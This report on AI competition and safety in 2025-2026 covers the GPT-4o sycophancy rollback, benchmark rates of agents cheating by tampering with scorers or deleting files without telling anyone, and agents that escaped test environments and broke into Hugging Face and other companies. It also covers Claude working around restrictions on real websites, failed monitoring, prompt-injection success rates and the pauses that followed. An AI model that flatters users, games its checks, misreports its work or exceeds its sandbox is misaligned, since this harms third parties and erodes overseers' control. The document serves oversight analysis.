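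The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

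OpenAI's account doesn't mention a competitor or a deadline. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year, and OpenAI had already released several updates to its personality. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. A company without rivals might also have released it to get people to use its product more.

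Competition may still have made those measurements more important, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can easily switch to another. But this is ordinary competition for customers rather than a race to finish first, so the update is weak evidence that racing causes accidents. It is better evidence against the idea that customers will keep a product safe, because they preferred the more harmful version, at least for the first few days.

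Extra time alone would probably not have revealed the sycophancy. Another month of the same automated tests would not have measured it, and users in a longer A/B test might have approved of the model even more. OpenAI needed time to investigate why its testers were uneasy, and it needed a reason to give their judgment more weight than its users' approval.

### How far models differ in one market

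Gray Swan published evidence on 1 December 2026 that competition has not forced every company down to the same level of safety. If it had, their models should perform about equally badly. The evidence is in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, cheat to complete ordinary work, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work or crossing a boundary they should respect.

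Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios and ran each version of each scenario five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asked an agent to free some storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
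| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it may explain small differences in the table, because the test has wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could give it a reason to please them, but it says it pays for the public tests itself.

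Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, even though the company faces the same rivals with each of them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Developers therefore have considerable freedom to make a model safer while competing. Only the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model, in which no team knows its own or any other team's capability, predicts that all competitors will choose the same level of safety.

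A company can also do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. Some attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that in Gray Swan's test, these attacks succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%).

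Racing could still make every model less safe than it would otherwise be, even though some are far safer than others. All 20 models come from a competitive industry, so the tracker has no comparison group of models developed without rivals. Customers also have reason to care about cheating, since an agent that fakes its results hasn't done the job they paid for. Developers may therefore compete to reduce cheating while neglecting dangers that fall mainly on other people.

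### A partial gate before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the US government began considering whether to examine such models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have asked companies to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days. President Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hold back American companies in competition with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

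The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The period is therefore not simply a wait before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The National Security Agency and other agencies were to design secret tests of hacking ability and decide which models the arrangement covers.

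If the reports about the withdrawn draft are accurate, fear of losing a race between countries, not companies, shortened a safety check by two-thirds before it began. The American companies had less reason to object, because a delay that applies to all of them does not reduce any company's lead over the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare.

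Participation is officially voluntary, and the order says that it does not create a licensing requirement. An article in Just Security called this its main flaw, because a voluntary system can't bind a developer who doesn't want to take part. Events soon made it look less voluntary:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another advanced model, Fable. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.
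- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The center is a critic of the administration, but the more sympathetic Foundation for American Innovation had also concluded by late June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), that companies in effect needed approval.

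The government can thus stop a release, as the FDA could with Covid-19 vaccines. But vaccine makers knew what evidence the FDA wanted, and all had to provide it, whereas the government has not published its framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the system relies on broad presidential discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking procedures.

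The secrecy matters for racing because outsiders can't check whether every competitor has to pass the same test. Anthropic lost sales of two models for 19 days while its rivals kept selling theirs. The Center for American Progress concedes that the models' hacking abilities may have justified this. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract, and a company that suspects favouritism may work on pleasing officials instead of making its models safer. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

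## Frontier AI developers in 2026: weakened promises, incidents and pauses

Government approval of new models matters more when AI companies don't reliably hold back dangerous ones themselves. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models of their time), had made important safety promises depend on what their rivals did. Later that year, models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and both paused some of their work.

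### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It has confirmed that the risk in the outside world has really changed.
- It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
- It judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
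- It keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of it. This makes some sense for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who can use another company's unguarded model gains little from OpenAI's. It doesn't make sense for accidents, because a competitor's release of a more dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a test.

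Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that such a promise made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it considered itself to be leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

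Making a promise conditional doesn't always weaken it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can both keep to a slower pace partly because each would speed up if the other did. But that threat won't deter a rival that is already releasing unsafe systems, which is the situation OpenAI's clause describes. Restraint by a single laboratory can also help, and in Gan's scenario it lowers the chance of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule would.

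On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that addressed the February decision. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

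Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, writing of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but believed Anthropic was trying its best.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful competitor makes the others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

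Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's rivals are drawn into both races at once, the one on safety and the one on speed. If even the most careful company's standards are far too low, copying them does little to make up for the extra speed. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, which can't show whether the gain in safety outweighs the loss of time.

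### Models that broke out of their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, so it was an accident.

OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

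More disclosures followed:

- **Late July.** Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. In one case, an outside evaluation environment had internet access because of a configuration mistake.
- **Summer.** Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.
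- **Late September.** OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.
- **9 October.** Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

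Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. As with laboratory accidents, a company with more reports isn't necessarily more careless.

In July both OpenAI and Anthropic had been running their models without some of the usual protections. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic said its models had lacked the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. A test of hacking ability has to let the model try to hack something, so a company without rivals might also have switched off these safeguards. It would then have depended on a secure test environment and close supervision.

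Both companies also pointed to reinforcement learning as a cause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). This kind of training can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had continued to treat its surroundings as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the real internet. These explanations of what went wrong in the models and their training don't show whether the companies would have caught the problem with more time.

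### A warning and a release date

The best evidence of haste comes from OpenAI's employees. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two of them warned senior executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the New York Times investigation that revealed the emails.

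This evidence is more direct than the evidence about Uber's test cars, because the executives themselves cited the schedule as a reason to continue. Their decision may well have mattered. Gioino notes that OpenAI's own report on the breach showed its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

The emails may not have concerned the kind of test that later went wrong. The executives wanted to release models on time, but OpenAI said the research model in the breach was never meant for public release and that no model planned for upcoming release was involved. The same weak monitoring could have affected both kinds of test, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

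The reported reply also doesn't mention a competitor, and a company can set a release date because of customers or investors rather than rivals. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, did blame competition. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, quotes Saxe as saying that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a fast-growing laboratory more intent on beating its rivals than on protecting its systems. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

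The breach is therefore good evidence that schedule pressure weakened a safety decision at OpenAI, and moderate evidence that racing contributed to the accident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta may all have had incidents because they were rushing, or because they train and test their models in similar ways. In either case, competition increases exposure to accidents because each company builds and has to test its own models with hacking abilities.

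### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work between July and the end of the year. A model's development starts with pretraining, when it learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes late in development.

| Company and date | What it slowed | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from late July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some hacking tests, on unreleased models | Several weeks for most of the training | July incidents |
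| OpenAI, from early August | Some work on its Astra model | Released on 3 September | Possible "critical" hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI, from late September | Training | 11 days | Another escape |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

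Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the company had pledged to stop development at that level until it had better controls. The slowdown therefore looks at least partly like a safety promise working as intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both Astra and the Hugging Face breach as evidence of growing risk.

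The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause.

Anthropic disclosed its first pauses around the beginning of September. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped building new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan dates the start of these moves to April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, so they were not only a response to the July incidents.

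These measures show a trade-off between speed and safety, because engineers securing Anthropic's systems could not build its products at the same time. The work also produced new safeguards. Anthropic built a tool that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

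Anthropic's delay in November had a different cause. Amodei wrote that before training the next generation, the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

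### Asking for a common brake

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed it within hours.

The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

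The signers said "intense competitive pressure" made it hard to slow down alone. Axios called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, even though all would prefer to slow down together. If that is right, only an enforced rule can help. But if companies would slow down once they trusted their rivals to do the same, as in some cases of Fudenberg and Koh's model, reliable inspection might be enough without heavy penalties.

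At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Neither company needed such a mechanism to make smaller changes. Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and the company has since begun working with some.

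### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

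1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that staff correct any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

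The accord's first layer covers accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. A check before public release would have come too late to prevent that breach, and the research model involved was never going to be released. In this respect, the accord covers more than the government's arrangement for examining models before release.

It is much weaker in other respects. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The outside auditor assesses the controls, but the company and its board remain responsible for correcting problems, so the audit isn't an external gate. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI.

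Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law later.

### China, profits and sincerity

The most common objection to slowing down is that China won't. "We can't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, arguing that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down proposals for cooperation. But Amodei notes that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

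Amodei also opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to 6 to 12 months and thinks it leaves room for precautions. He proposes holding safety talks with China while keeping export controls on it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project accepts that the lead is short but concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and no company or country has a lead that long. He would have development resume only if China proved determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

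The dispute is partly about how much a delay of a few months would improve safety. If the main need is better security, the American lead may be long enough to allow the delay. If nobody will know how to control far more capable AI for years, the lead is too short, and any country that waits alone will eventually be overtaken.

A common slowdown could also suit the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards but acknowledged that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' advantage, while one that bound only the leaders would let smaller companies catch up. Leading companies would therefore have reason to ask for a rule covering everyone, whether they were worried about safety or their market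 position.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, also doubted the companies' sincerity, noting that technology companies have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, found that some researchers at these companies also feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

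### Whether the racers stopped

The pauses can be read as proof that companies in a race are able to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted valuable training, though no law required it and Nolan was reporting that each was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around a trillion dollars. Anthropic delayed its next model only nine months after dropping its promise to pause even if competitors did not, so it was still willing to slow down after weakening that promise.

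On a less favourable reading, the pauses were short and left the race as it was. Accidents were not the only reason for them, since OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of a test result, and Anthropic says nothing had gone wrong before it delayed pretraining. But the other pauses did follow accidents, including OpenAI's in September, when it had already had two months to learn from the Hugging Face incident.

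The pauses were short. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

A model built by Lifland's group predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic gave up little technical progress, although it could still lose customers by releasing a product late. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would pause when it had more to lose.

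Another of Anthropic's measures has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. After training an AI model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help improve future models. AI now does much of the work of building new AI, so a wait after each model slows every later step. Lifland's group predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain, and a delay makes an accident less likely only if the company uses the time for safety work.

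The pauses could still improve safety even if they put a company's position at little risk. Six weeks could be enough to fix a security weakness, whatever the effect on the pace of research. But the low risk limits what we can learn from the pauses about racing. Anthropic's first pauses also overlapped with OpenAI's in August, so neither company had to pause while its main rival continued all its training. The delay to January may be a harder test if OpenAI goes ahead in the meantime.

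Outsiders can't yet tell how much a pause has changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Evaluators inside the companies could check which training runs have stopped and what the staff are doing instead, but a rival would have reason to slow down in response only if the evaluators were free to report their findings.
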